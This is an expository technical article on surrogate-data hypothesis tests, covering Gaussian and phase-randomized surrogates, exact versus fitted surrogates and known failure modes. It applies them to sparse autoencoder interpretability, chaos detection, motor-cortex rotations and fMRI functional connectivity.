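# Surrogate-data controls for unsupervised interpretability: keeping the covariance of activations and destroying their higher-order structure

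## What does a surrogate-data control keep, and what does it remove?

A surrogate-data control compares a real dataset with artificial datasets, called surrogates, that share a few chosen statistics with it and are otherwise random. The shared statistics are usually the mean and the covariance. If an analysis gives the same result on both, the shared statistics are enough to explain it. If the results differ, something else in the data contributes. Physicists and neuroscientists have used such controls since the early 1990s, at first mostly to check whether an irregular signal was more than correlated noise.

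*Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) shows a signal with bursts that could be mistaken for a sign of groups of neurons synchronizing. The signal is plain correlated noise that has been cubed, which exaggerates large values. A surrogate with the same autocorrelation and distribution of values bursts in the same way.

The same control applies to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Here the data are a network's internal activations, and the analysis is a method that extracts "features" from them without labels. Researchers have run few direct experiments of this kind on language models, and much of the rest of this section is mathematics or comes from older fields.

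### Second-order statistics and the rest

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a given layer, it represents each token by a list of $d$ numbers, called the activation vector. The vectors for $n$ tokens form a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns.

The mean $\mu$ is the average row. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table whose entry $\Sigma_{jk}$ is the average product of the deviations of coordinates $j$ and $k from their means; its diagonal holds the variances. Together these are the second-order statistics. With $d = 768$, the covariance alone has 295,296 distinct entries for a surrogate to keep. These statistics do not depend on the order of the rows. For ordered data, such as a signal sampled over time, the second-order statistics also include the autocorrelation (how the signal correlates with delayed copies of itself), which surrogates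 based on the Fourier transform preserve.

Higher-order structure is everything in a distribution that the mean and covariance leave open. The usual single-number measure of it is excess kurtosis. For a variable $s$ with mean zero and variance one, it is

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}[s^4] - 3.$$

The fourth power gives rare large values most of the weight, so heavy tails raise $\kappa$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists the standard values as 0 for a Gaussian, $-6/5$ for a uniform distribution and 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. A fair coin flip between $-1$ and $+1$ has $\kappa = -2$.

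The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the natural surrogate because it has no free higher-order structure at all. Its density is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right),$$

and nothing appears in it but $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Every other average follows from those two. For a Gaussian with mean zero, for instance, $\mathbb{E}[x_j^2 x_k^2] = \Sigma_{jj}\Sigma_{kk} + 2\Sigma_{jk}^2$. Setting $j = k$ and the variance to one gives 3, which is where the 3 in the kurtosis formula comes from. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian also has the highest entropy, which gives "otherwise random" a precise meaning.

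Whitening is a linear change of coordinates, for example $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$, that makes the covariance the identity matrix, so every coordinate has variance one and no two coordinates correlate. For Gaussian data, the density of $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|^2/2)$. This depends only on the length of $z$, so the cloud looks the same in every direction. For data in general, whitening makes the covariance rotationally symmetric but not necessarily the whole distribution, although *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes all whitened data as rotationally symmetric.

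### Two clouds with one covariance

For example, a source might be zero 90% of the time and otherwise equal $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability. Its mean is then zero, its variance is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and its excess kurtosis is $0.1 \times 100 - 3 = 7$. Two independent sources of this kind can give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points in a plane, which we can compare with a round Gaussian cloud.

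| Property | Round Gaussian cloud | Two sparse sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Covariance | identity | identity |
| Points exactly at the centre | none | 81% |
| Points at distance $\sqrt{10}$ or more | 0.7% | 19% |
| Excess kurtosis along either axis | 0 | 7 |
| Excess kurtosis along a diagonal | 0 | 3.5 |

Principal component analysis uses only the covariance, so it cannot distinguish these two clouds. A plot can, because the round cloud is a smooth blob, while the sparse cloud has most of its points piled at the centre, a few on the axes and 1% at four corners. The round cloud is the Gaussian surrogate of the sparse one. The surrogate keeps the spread in every direction but loses the pile at the centre, and the two axes no longer stand out from other directions.

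The last two rows of the table matter most for what follows. For a unit vector at angle $\theta$, the excess kurtosis of the sparse cloud along that direction is $7(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$. It is highest along the axes, where a single source contributes, and lowest along the diagonals, where the two sources contribute equally, because a mixture of independent sources is closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. Someone who did not know the axes could therefore find them by looking for the least Gaussian directions.

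### What ICA and sparse autoencoders optimise

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method based on that observation. In the notation of *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024), the observed vector is $X = AS$, where the entries of $S$ are independent sources and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. ICA first whitens the data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes this as solving half the problem, because uncorrelated components need not be independent and any rotation of whitened data is still white. Since all these rotations have the same covariance, ICA can use only higher-order structure to choose between them. It picks the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, for example by maximising their absolute excess kurtosis. This choice is well determined only if at most one source is Gaussian.

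A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) traces the idea back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in 1996; SAEs are now a common way to look for interpretable features in language models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes out a plain version, trained on a vision model. An encoder maps an activation $x$ with 768 coordinates to a code $z$ with 8,192, and a decoder maps it back:

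$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the 8,192 units is a latent, with its own encoder and decoder direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the average size of the entries of $z$, and this second term pushes most entries to zero. People assign meanings to latents after training by examining the inputs on which they are active, since the objective includes no measure of meaning.

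A latent with encoder direction $w$ computes $w \cdot x$ and adds a bias. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits this product into a fixed shift, $w \cdot \mu$, and a varying signal, $w \cdot (x - \mu)$, which has variance $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$. For an already trained latent, a surrogate with the same mean and covariance therefore keeps the mean and variance of $w \cdot x$, whatever the direction $w$, and only the shape of its distribution can differ. In the two-cloud example, a latent that reads the horizontal axis and switches on above 3 is active on 5% of the sparse points and about 0.13% of the Gaussian ones.

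### From comparison to test

One surrogate gives a comparison. Several give a statistical test, which begins with a null hypothesis, a dull account of the data that one would like to rule out. For Gaussian surrogates of activations the null is that the rows are independent draws from some normal distribution. The analyst generates $M$ surrogates under the null, then computes the same number, the discriminating statistic, on the real data and on every surrogate. It can be almost anything, from an average fourth power to the reconstruction error of an SAE trained from scratch on each dataset. If $r$ of the $M$ surrogates give a value at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is

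$$p = \frac{r+1}{M+1}.$$

Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, justifies this formula by exchangeability. If the null is true and the surrogates come from the right distribution, the real dataset is exchangeable with the $M$ surrogates, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ (ignoring ties). The chance that it ranks first is $1/(M+1)$. With 19 surrogates that is 1 in 20, so an analyst who rejects the null only when the real statistic ranks first among the 20 will wrongly reject a true null 5% of the time. With 18 surrogates the rate would be 5.3%, slightly too high. A two-sided test, which counts an extreme at either end, needs 39 surrogates, since $2/40$ is also 5%. Using more surrogates makes the test somewhat better at detecting real departures from the null, but the test is valid without them.

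Reporting $r/M$ instead, as an estimate of how often the null produces so extreme a value, can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this error is most serious when there are many tests. Their example is a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a more extreme statistic than all their permutations and receive a p-value of zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. Similarly, testing each of 8,192 latents in an SAE against 1,000 surrogates would give about eight zeros by chance.

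Ties need care when the statistic is a count, such as the number of latents that never activate. *Global envelope tests for spatial processes* (2013) breaks ties to keep the test exact. The definition of $r$ above instead counts ties against the real data, which is simpler and makes the test conservative.

Schreiber and Schmitz also discourage reporting how many standard deviations the data lie from the surrogate average, because many useful statistics are far from normally distributed. Ranking the data's value among the surrogate values avoids this problem. They also insist on choosing the statistic without looking at how it behaves on the data under test. If an analyst tries twenty statistics and reports the one that separates the data from the surrogates, the test's false-positive rate is no longer 5%.

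Failure to reject the null is weak evidence for it, because the statistic may not detect the structure that is present. For example, if the sparse source above were instead nonzero a third of the time, with values $\pm\sqrt{3}$, its excess kurtosis would be exactly zero, even though it would take only three values and clearly not be Gaussian. A test based on the kurtosis of that source would miss this however much data there were. Rejection shows that the data are not Gaussian, but it does not show that a feature is meaningful.

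### Exact and fitted surrogates

The rank argument assumed that surrogates come from the distribution the data would have under the null. But nobody knows the true mean and covariance of a model's activations, and the null covers a family of Gaussians. An analyst can estimate the mean and covariance and draw fresh samples from the fitted Gaussian, in which case each surrogate's sample covariance will vary around the estimate. Alternatively, the analyst can adjust each surrogate until its sample mean and covariance exactly equal those of the data.

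Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, call these typical and constrained realisations, and compared them on one-dimensional data. The exact version takes one extra step. Draw a Gaussian sample $x$ with sample mean $\hat\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_k$, then rescale it to the data's values $\hat\mu_o$ and $\hat\sigma_o$:

$$x'(i) = \hat\mu_o + \left(x(i) - \hat\mu_k\right)\frac{\hat\sigma_o}{\hat\sigma_k}.$$

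The simulations used 5,000 trials per setting, with 39 surrogates per trial and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. When the statistic was the raw average of $x^4$, the test with fitted surrogates almost never rejected a true Gaussian null, but it was also much less able to recognise uniform data as non-Gaussian. Exact surrogates restored both the 5% false-positive rate and the lost power. A standardised statistic, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, worked equally well with either kind of surrogate.

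This happens because the average of $x^4$ depends heavily on the sample variance. For $n$ standard normal values, the average has variance $96/n$ across samples, of which $72/n$ comes from chance variation in the sample variance. Fitted surrogates have the full $96/n$. The real data are compared with a Gaussian fitted to their own variance, which leaves only $24/n$, so the average varies twice as widely across surrogates as it should. This ratio does not depend on $n$, so a larger sample makes any given departure from the Gaussian easier to detect but doesn't correct the false-positive rate.

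A statistic is pivotal if its distribution is the same for every member of the null family. The standardised fourth moment is pivotal for the Gaussian null, so fitted surrogates are safe to use with it. Few of the statistics that interpretability researchers care about are known to be pivotal. An SAE's reconstruction error, for example, depends on the covariance. With exact matching, the statistic doesn't need to be pivotal. Howes gives the general principle of conditioning on a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about which member of the family produced them. For Gaussians, that summary is the sample mean and covariance. Once these are fixed, the data have the same distribution whichever Gaussian produced them, so the rank argument holds again.

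According to *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series*, surrogates that match the data too closely reduce the power of the test. At the extreme, a surrogate that matched everything would be a copy, and no statistic could separate it from the data. For activations, a surrogate that also keeps the distribution of values in each coordinate looks more like the output of a real network, but a feature that shows up as heavy tails in one coordinate will then be present in the surrogates too, so the test will no longer detect it.

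## How does phase randomization work, and what hypothesis does it test?

Phase randomization makes surrogates for ordered data, such as a signal sampled at regular times. It keeps the power spectrum, which is the variance at each frequency, and randomizes the phases, which determine how the oscillations at different frequencies line up.

Physicists took up phase randomization around 1990 because claims of chaos had become hard to check. A chaotic system follows a deterministic rule, yet its output looks irregular. The usual evidence for chaos in a measured signal was a low "correlation dimension", an estimate of how many variables the underlying system needs, but plain correlated noise could also give a low estimate. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, credit Kaplan and Cohen with the first Fourier-based control for chaos that they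 knew of. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, developed the idea into a hypothesis test with many surrogates. They argued that an error bar on the surrogates' dimension needs only a model of the null hypothesis, while an error bar on the dimension of the data would need a model of the process behind it, which nobody has.

One of their examples uses 4,096 points from the Mackey–Glass equation, which is chaotic with a dimension of about 3. They deliberately sampled the signal far too often and analysed it badly. The estimated dimension levelled off at a low value, as expected for chaos, but it also did so for the surrogates. The levelling off therefore came from the autocorrelation and was not evidence of chaos, even though the signal was chaotic. With sparser sampling and a better analysis, the data differed clearly from the surrogates.

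### The algorithm

Take a series $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$.

1. Compute the discrete Fourier transform, $X_k = \sum_n x_n e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$. Each $X_k$ is a complex number with an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\phi_k$.
2. For each frequency $k$ strictly between $0$ and $N/2$, draw an angle $\varphi_k$ uniformly from $[0, 2\pi)$ and multiply $X_k$ by $e^{i\varphi_k}$.
3. Multiply the mirror entry $X_{N-k}$ by $e^{-i\varphi_k}$. Leave $X_0$ alone, since it holds the mean. If $N$ is even, $X_{N/2}$ must stay real, so at most its sign can change.
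4. Apply the inverse transform.

The third step imposes conjugate symmetry so that the resulting series is real-valued. This step is easy to get wrong. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, note that an earlier paper from Theiler's group gave incorrect pseudocode for it. Code that skips the step and discards the imaginary part of the output returns a series with the wrong spectrum.

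For example, the four-point series $(6, -1, -4, -1)$ has the transform $(0, 10, 4, 10)$. Only the angle for $k = 1$ is free. Suppose we draw 53.13°, whose cosine is 3/5 and whose sine is 4/5. Then $X_1$ becomes $6 + 8i$, $X_3$ becomes $6 - 8i$, and the inverse transform gives $(4, -5, -2, 3)$.

| Quantity | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 6, −1, −4, −1 | 4, −5, −2, 3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |
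| Sum of squares | 54 | 54 |
| Products one step apart, wrapping round | −4 | −4 |
| Products two steps apart, wrapping round | −46 | −46 |
| Products one step apart, no wrapping | 2 | −16 |
| Sum of cubes | 150 | −42 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1,554 | 978 |

The Wiener–Khinchin theorem explains the rows that agree. In its discrete form, it relates the circular autocovariance, in which the last point has the first as its neighbour, to the power spectrum:

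$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} x_n\, x_{(n-\tau)\bmod N} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k} |X_k|^2\, e^{2\pi i k\tau/N}.$$

The right-hand side contains the squared amplitudes but no phases, so changing the phases does not affect it. For $\tau = 1$ in the example, it equals $(100i - 16 - 100i)/16 = -1$, which is the $-4$ in the table divided by $N$.

The method only approximately preserves the ordinary autocovariance, which doesn't wrap around. The discrepancy is very large for four points. For a long series it is of order $\tau/N$, so it usually doesn't matter at short delays, with one exception discussed below.

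### Several channels

Many recordings have several channels measured at once, and their correlations with each other are also second-order statistics. Prichard and Theiler preserve them by drawing one angle for each frequency and adding it to the phase of every channel:

$$\tilde{X}_j(f) = X_j(f)\, e^{i\varphi(f)}, \qquad \text{with the same } \varphi(f) \text{ for all } j.$$

The cross-spectrum of channels $j$ and $k$ contains their linear relation. It is the complex conjugate of $j$'s Fourier transform multiplied by $k$'s transform, so at each frequency its amplitude is $A_jA_k$ and its phase is $\phi_k - \phi_j$. Adding the same random angle to both phases leaves this difference unchanged, which preserves the cross-correlations at every (circular) delay. Adding separate random angles $\varphi_j$ and $\varphi_k$ multiplies the cross-spectrum by $e^{i(\varphi_k - \varphi_j)}$, which averages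 to zero over random draws.

For instance, suppose two channels are both $(6, -1, -4, -1)$, so their correlation is 1. Rotating the phases of both by a shared angle of 53.13° turns each into $(4, -5, -2, 3)$, and the correlation stays at 1. If the second channel is rotated by −53.13° instead, it becomes $(4, 3, -2, -5)$ and the correlation drops to −0.19. Each channel still has its original power spectrum, so checking the channels separately would not reveal the change in correlation.

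When the data have several channels, adding the same random angles to every channel's phases keeps the phase differences between channels, while replacing every channel's phases with the same new ones would erase them. With only one channel, the choice makes no difference. If we treat an activation matrix's tokens as time steps and its coordinates as channels, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the cross-covariance at zero delay, so adding shared angles preserves it exactly.

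### The null hypothesis

The null is that a stationary linear Gaussian process produced the data. Such a process has the form

$$x_t = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{q} a_k x_{t-k} + \sigma e_t,$$

where the $e_t$ are independent standard normal draws. "Linear" means that each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. "Gaussian" refers to the noise and hence to the whole series. "Stationary" means that the statistical properties do not change over time, which requires constant coefficients and, in addition, coefficients for which the series does not blow up. The order $q$ can be as large as one likes. The multivariate null is the same, with vectors for $x_t$ and matrices for the coefficients.

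Fixing the spectrum is enough because the mean and autocovariance completely determine a process of this kind. If the process also wrapped round, so that the end of the series joined smoothly onto its beginning, the phases would be uniform and independent of the amplitudes. The mean and the amplitudes would then form a sufficient statistic, so randomizing the phases would give exact surrogates in the sense of the previous section. Real records don't wrap round, so the test is approximate.

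Theiler and colleagues place this null hypothesis between two others in a hierarchy. The simpler one is that the values are independent draws from a single distribution, which an analyst can test by shuffling the series. The more general one is that a fixed, invertible distortion acted on a linear Gaussian process, and testing it requires amplitude-adjusted surrogates.

Rejecting the null means at least one of the three adjectives is wrong, but we can't tell which. The null also has to be plausible. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of hormone concentrations, which are never negative and so cannot be Gaussian. We would learn nothing new from rejecting a Gaussian null for them, and failing to reject it would not persuade anyone. ReLU outputs are never negative either, so a plain Gaussian null is false for them before any test.

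### Known failures and their remedies

#### Mismatched ends

The Fourier transform treats the record as one period of an endlessly repeating signal. If the last value is far from the first, the repeated signal jumps where one period meets the next. A jump has power at all frequencies, and the phases make the frequency components add up at that point. Randomizing the phases spreads this power over the whole surrogate as high-frequency roughness that the data lack.

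Schreiber and Schmitz demonstrate this with 1,500 points of a strongly correlated linear process, $s_n = 1.9 s_{n-1} - 0.9001 s_{n-2} + \eta_n$. They measure the mismatch by

$$\gamma_{\text{jump}} = \frac{(s_1 - s_N)^2}{\sum_n (s_n - \langle s\rangle)^2},$$

which was only 0.45% in their example. That was enough to dominate the high-frequency end of the spectrum and make the surrogate visibly rougher than the data. A nonlinear predictor would easily detect the difference and wrongly reject a true null. The simplest remedy is to trim the record until its ends match. A stretch of 1,350 points brought the mismatch down to 0.00001% and the roughness disappeared.

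Another option is to append a reversed copy of the series before the transform. Guarín López, Orozco Gutierrez and Delgado Trejos (2010) attribute this method to Nakamura and colleagues in *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series*. Theiler and colleagues tried tapering the series to zero at both ends, but the taper adds a spurious low frequency.

Schreiber, in *Constrained randomization of time series data*, avoids the Fourier transform. His method randomly shuffles the data, then swaps pairs of values until the autocorrelation matches its target, which can be the ordinary autocorrelation. One surrogate for the 1,500-point example took six hours on a late-1990s PC, so losing 10% of the data was the better option.

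#### Drifting statistics

Phase-randomized surrogates are stationary even when the data are not. A linear process whose coefficients drift can therefore differ from its surrogates, causing the test to reject the null even though the process is linear. Guarín López and colleagues demonstrated this with a damped linear oscillator. Its period averaged 50 steps and rose and fell every 250 steps, and they adjusted the noise to compensate for the resulting changes in variance. The test rejected the null using 99 standard amplitude-adjusted surrogates.

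Their remedy, which extends Nakamura's, randomizes only the phases above a cutoff frequency. This preserves the slow trends in the surrogates, and in this example it eliminated the false rejection. But if the cutoff is too high, the surrogates are nearly copies of the data and the test can miss real nonlinearity, while too low a cutoff destroys the trends and brings back the false rejections.

Schreiber's swapping method can instead constrain the surrogates to keep the drift. Schreiber and Schmitz applied it to 1,500 daily returns of a German bond future, whose volatility changes over the months. Their surrogates matched the data's autocorrelation at lags up to five days and its running mean and variance in 100-day windows. They then found no discrepancy between the data and 19 surrogates on a measure of time asymmetry.

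#### Strong periodicity

A sine wave that completes exactly ten cycles in the record has all its power at one frequency, and its surrogate is a shifted copy. If it completes ten and a half cycles, most of its power falls on the neighbouring frequencies 10 and 11. In the data, the phases of these two components combine to give a steady oscillation. After randomization, the components drift in and out of step, so the surrogate's amplitude rises and falls.

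In 1993 Theiler and colleagues studied this problem more generally, in signals that stay correlated with their distant past. They found that surrogate tests tend to indicate nonlinearity in such signals even when the process is linear. For this reason, they were inclined to dismiss some signs of nonlinearity they saw in one dataset from a Santa Fe Institute competition.

The remedies are weaker here. The record should be much longer than the time over which the oscillation keeps its rhythm, which is not always possible. In *Local Analysis of Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, Nagarajan reduced the error in the surrogate's spectrum for a noisy sine wave with a period of four steps by rebuilding the surrogate from its few dominant components. This helps when the periodic part is simple and already known.

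### Which statistics detect a departure?

The power of a surrogate test, the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false, depends heavily on the discriminating statistic. Schreiber and Schmitz (1997), in *On the discrimination power of measures for nonlinearity in a time series*, compared five statistics on four nonlinear systems. They added noise to three of the signals, generating it by phase-randomizing the signal itself. The noise had the same spectrum as the signal, so no statistic could succeed by picking up a change in the autocorrelation.

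The statistics were:

- the correlation dimension;
- a simplified version of the BDS statistic, which compares how often short stretches of the series resemble each other with how often they would if the values were independent;
- a nonlinear prediction error, which forecasts the next value by averaging what followed similar stretches elsewhere in the series;
- a third-order autocovariance, the average of $x_n x_{n-\tau} x_{n-2\tau}$;
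- time asymmetry, the average of $(x_n - x_{n-\tau})^3$, which is zero in expectation for a linear Gaussian process because such a process looks the same forwards and backwards.

The Hénon column below gives the largest noise amplitude, relative to the signal, at which the test had 95% power. The other columns give the test's power. The tests had a false-positive rate of 10%, so a power of about 0.10 is no better than chance.

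| Statistic | Hénon map, noise tolerated | Lorenz system | NMR laser | Sum of 16 tent maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation dimension | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| BDS | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Third-order autocovariance | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Time asymmetry | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Time asymmetry is the best statistic in two columns but useless in the Lorenz column. The Lorenz equations stay the same when two of the three variables, including the recorded one, change sign, so the long-run average of any product of three recorded values is zero. The third-order autocovariance fails for the same reason. Excess kurtosis had a similar problem with the three-valued source in the previous section, where it was zero. The prediction error comes first only in the Lorenz column but works reasonably well in all four, and Schreiber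 and Schmitz recommend it when there is no independent data on which to compare statistics. Their ranking is for signals from a few physical and mathematical systems, and there is no particular reason to expect the same order for network activations.

The test's power also depends on the data. When Theiler and colleagues summed the outputs of one to four independent Hénon maps, the evidence for nonlinearity grew with the length of the series and shrank with the number of maps. This resembles the two-cloud example, where a mixture of sources was closer to Gaussian than either source alone.

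Using more channels doesn't always make nonlinearity easier to detect. On 512 points from the Lorenz system, Prichard and Theiler detected it more easily from one variable and its delayed copies when the samples were close together in time, but from all three variables when they were further apart. The test can also miss nonlinearity. Guarín López and colleagues tried three kinds of surrogate on a weakly nonlinear Duffing oscillator, using mutual information between successive values as the statistic, and none led to a rejection of the null hypothesis.

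Comparing a statistic between two datasets needs a different design. Subtracting the surrogate average within each condition and comparing what remains can mislead, because the difference between two null models is not necessarily a valid null for the difference between the conditions. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) explain this problem in *Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets*. They instead exchange phases between recordings, first within each condition and then across both. This splits the observed difference into three parts, due to the spectra, the phases and the dependence between the two.

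## What have surrogate controls shown about brain recordings and natural images?

Neuroscientists have used surrogate controls on data that resemble a network's activations, with many units recorded at once under many conditions, and have argued for years about what the results mean. Research on natural images is even closer to interpretability work, because it used ICA and sparse coding long before anyone applied ICA or SAEs to language models.

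### Rotations in neural populations

A recording of a neural population is a three-way table, with one entry for each time, neuron and experimental condition. Researchers often look for patterns that appear only in the population as a whole. For instance, while a monkey reaches for a target, two suitable weighted sums of firing rates in its motor cortex trace an arc when plotted against each other, and the arc turns the same way for different reaches. Some neuroscientists take these rotations as a sign that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which each state drives the next.

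Firing rates change smoothly, neurons correlate with each other and similar reaches evoke similar responses. As *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains, an experimenter can find many specific patterns by chance in data with enough dimensions. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham built surrogates that keep the simpler features, which Li (2018) lists in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* as the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of signals across neurons.

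*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* writes out the method. Let $\bar Z_{tkc}$ be the activity at time $t$ of neuron $k$ in condition $c$, after subtracting the means. The covariance across times is

$$\Sigma^{T}_{ij} = \sum_{k}\sum_{c} \bar Z_{ikc}\,\bar Z_{jkc},$$

and the covariances across neurons and across conditions have the same form, each summing over the other two indices. The surrogates come from the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the means and these three matrices on average. The match holds only on average, so these are fitted surrogates in the sense of the first section. An analyst can also keep fewer matrices, for example only the covariance across times, to see which simple feature is enough to explain a result.

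These surrogates keep much less than the full covariance of the table. With 100 neurons, 50 times and 20 conditions, the three matrices have 6,535 distinct entries in total. The full covariance matrix of the 100,000 values has about five billion, including the covariance between one neuron's activity at one time and another neuron's activity a moment later.

A small example shows why this matters for rotations. Suppose two neurons are recorded at four time steps in each of four conditions. In each condition, the pair of firing rates moves around a circle in steps of 90°, and the conditions start at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In one recording, all four conditions turn anticlockwise, while in another, those starting at 90° and 270° turn clockwise instead. The two recordings have the same means and three covariance matrices. In the first, a single rotation predicts every next state perfectly, but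 in the second, no single rotation applied to all four conditions does better than always predicting zero.

Elsayed and Cunningham tested two earlier findings. The first was that although single neurons in prefrontal cortex respond to a mixture of the stimulus and the animal's decision, some weighted sums of neurons follow mostly one or the other. Surrogates with all three covariances largely reproduced this, so the covariances were enough to explain it. The second finding was of rotations in motor cortex activity, which were stronger in the recordings than in the surrogates.

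This second result rules out an explanation of the rotations in terms of three separate covariances, but it does not show that motor cortex has higher-order structure in the sense used here. A least-squares fit of a rotation uses only products of firing rates at the same or successive times, which are second-order statistics. A Gaussian surrogate that kept the full covariance between all neurons at all times would therefore have the same rotations as the data.

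The test's result also depends on the number of neurons recorded. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used the same kind of surrogate, with 1,000 draws. The rotational dynamics were significant for the whole neural population but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match their few muscle and movement signals, so they compared those signals with equally small samples of neurons instead. They also trained artificial networks to control a model arm and found rotations even after removing the recurrent connections, through which a network's activity feeds back into itself. Rotations that exceed those in the surrogates could therefore come from limb feedback rather than from dynamics inside the motor cortex.

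### Does functional connectivity change during a scan?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen in regions of the brain. Functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions' signals. Many researchers compute it in a short window that slides along the scan, and interpret changes in the correlation as the brain switching between states.

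Short windows give noisy correlations. A one-minute window with a measurement every two seconds has only 30 points. Across such windows, the correlation between two independent white noise signals would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Real fMRI signals are also smooth in time, so they have fewer effectively independent points and their correlations vary more.

A process with fixed statistics could therefore have produced the changes, and phase-randomized surrogates can test this. The most careful treatment from 2017 is *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI*, by Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues. They used scans of people at rest from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. They compared phase randomization with autoregressive surrogates, which the analyst generates by fitting a linear rule that predicts each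 value from earlier ones and then running it with fresh noise. Both methods assume a stationary, linear, Gaussian process. For most participants, the test could not reject this null hypothesis.

The result depended considerably on how the surrogate was fitted. Some earlier studies had fitted the autoregressive rule to one pair of regions at a time. *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI* reports that Liégeois and colleagues found changing connectivity in 306 of 6,441 pairs with this method, but in fewer than 40 when they fitted all regions together. They also showed with simulated data that fitting pairs separately can give false positives. One reason is that the omitted regions influence both regions in a pair, so a pair taken from a larger autoregressive system does not generally follow a short autoregressive rule of its own.

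#### What a rejection means here

Rejecting the null does not show that the statistics of the brain's activity drift over time. Liégeois and colleagues stress that stationarity is a property of the ensemble of all recordings a process could have produced. A process can switch between states and still be stationary, as long as each state's probability is the same at every moment.

For example, suppose two regions, each with variance one, have a correlation of 0.6 in one state and −0.6 in the other, and each state is present half the time. The overall correlation is zero. If the two signals $x$ and $y$ were jointly Gaussian overall, the average of $x^2y^2$ would then be 1. Instead it is $1 + 2 \times 0.36 = 1.72$ in each state, and therefore overall. A surrogate test could detect this difference, but the difference is non-Gaussian structure in a stationary process.

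#### What a failure to reject means

A failure to reject the null model also doesn't show that connectivity is static in the everyday sense. An autoregressive process has dynamics, since its present state affects the next, and its windowed correlations rise and fall partly for that reason. Liégeois and colleagues found that autoregressive models explained the observed fluctuations significantly better than models with only a fixed correlation matrix, and better than a popular model with discrete brain states. So the null model, which the test failed to reject for most participants, described the dynamics well.

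Liegeois, Yeo and Van de Ville (2021) later argued that null-model testing helps to characterise the statistical properties of a measure of brain dynamics, but should not be a mandatory step in validating it. I think a comparison between patients and healthy people shows this most clearly. Phase-randomized surrogates keep each person's autocorrelation. If a disease changes the autocorrelation, a measure that depends on it will have the same value in each person's data and surrogates, yet it may still distinguish the two groups.

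*Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models*, a 2018 position paper, criticises a null model that Laumann and colleagues had used. Its criterion is that a null model should rest on assumptions that would fail if the phenomenon of interest were present, and should be tested with a statistic sensitive enough to detect the failure. By this criterion, a surrogate that already contains part of the phenomenon cannot be used to test whether the phenomenon exists.

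Some studies do find more variation in real recordings than in surrogates. *Dynamic functional connectivity as a neural correlate of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* made 100 phase-randomized surrogates per person, averaged each connectivity measure over them and compared the averages with the real values across people. The real values were significantly higher for every measure. This need not conflict with the Human Connectome Project results, even if we ignore the differences in measures and participants. If everyone's real value were half a standard deviation above their surrogate average, a test on one person's data would rarely reject the null, but a paired test across 50 people would give a $t$-value of around 3.5, which is highly significant.

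#### Shared or separate phases

As the previous section explained, adding the same random angles to every channel keeps the correlations between channels, while adding separate angles destroys them. Brain-scan studies use both versions. *Revealing brain network dynamics during the emotional state of suspense using TDA* used the same angles for all regions within each of 492 people, because its null hypothesis was that the correlations exist but do not change. *Empirical evidence for structural balance theory in functional brain networks*, from 2026, instead removed the phase relationships responsible for the coupling between regions. A result that exceeds those surrogates may show only that regions are coupled, which was not in doubt. A methods section that mentions only "phase-randomized surrogates" omits the most important choice, which is whether the channels shared the same angles.

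### Recent studies of electrical recordings

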